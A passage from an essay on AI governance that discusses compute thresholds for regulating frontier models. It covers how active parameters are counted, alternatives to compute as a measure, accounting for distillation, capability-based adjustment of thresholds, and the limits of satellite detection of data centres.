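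A milder form of the problem already exists on GPUs. The usual figure for DeepSeek-V3's training, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, includes only the parameters that are active for each token. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25, well over the EU's threshold. Developers and regulators agree on the lower figure because the chips never perform the other operations. If future models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token, they will fall further below the thresholds without necessarily being less capable, and this could happen long before neuromorphic chips are competitive.

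### Alternatives, and compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its effects on the public. They advise against general measures of the developer, such as its number of employees, because some of the most important AI companies are small, while a huge firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. Tests of dangerous abilities and measures of public impact are closer to what regulators care about, but the tests are immature, and the developer of a downloadable model may not know who uses it.

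Existing laws combine several measures. The EU can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results, the size of its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that the numerical criteria don't cover. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

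Better accounting could close some of the gaps in a compute threshold. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher, so a small student of DeepSeek's R1 would count for more than R1 itself. Aguirre's cap also covers all the compute that goes into a single output, including long reasoning, which the training thresholds in Ansari's survey of existing regimes do not count. This accounting is much harder to audit, because a developer may train on text from many models without knowing which ones produced it or how much compute each model used.

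Regulators could also use capability tests to set the compute threshold rather than replace it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models did. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored well above GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the training compute. An EU threshold meant to catch every model as capable as GPT-4 would have needed to fall below 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The method requires reliable tests and a regulator willing to act quickly on the results, but unlike a brain estimate, it would respond to changes in the technology.

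Experts who took part in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that different decisions need different thresholds. The threshold for examining a model more closely can therefore differ from the one for allowing its developer to release it.

Compute fits the first of those roles best, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Once a model exists to be tested, someone could steal it, as Belfield points out, or it might already be impossible to contain, which is MIRI's main worry. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer has to run some tests, which cost a small fraction of what the training did.

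The models that a threshold misses are a bigger problem. Open models trained with around 5 × 10^24 FLOP have matched the general abilities of much larger ones, and a threshold low enough to cover them all would be very hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need large and distinctive cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket. Running at 40 per cent of its peak performance, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month.

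This is a bigger problem for a treaty that has to prevent every violation than for a law that requires well-known companies to report their work. The strongest capabilities have tended to appear first at the companies with the largest computers, and a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 easily covers those companies. In 2025, AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, governments that scrutinize the first developer to reach a dangerous capability would have roughly that long to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same ability.
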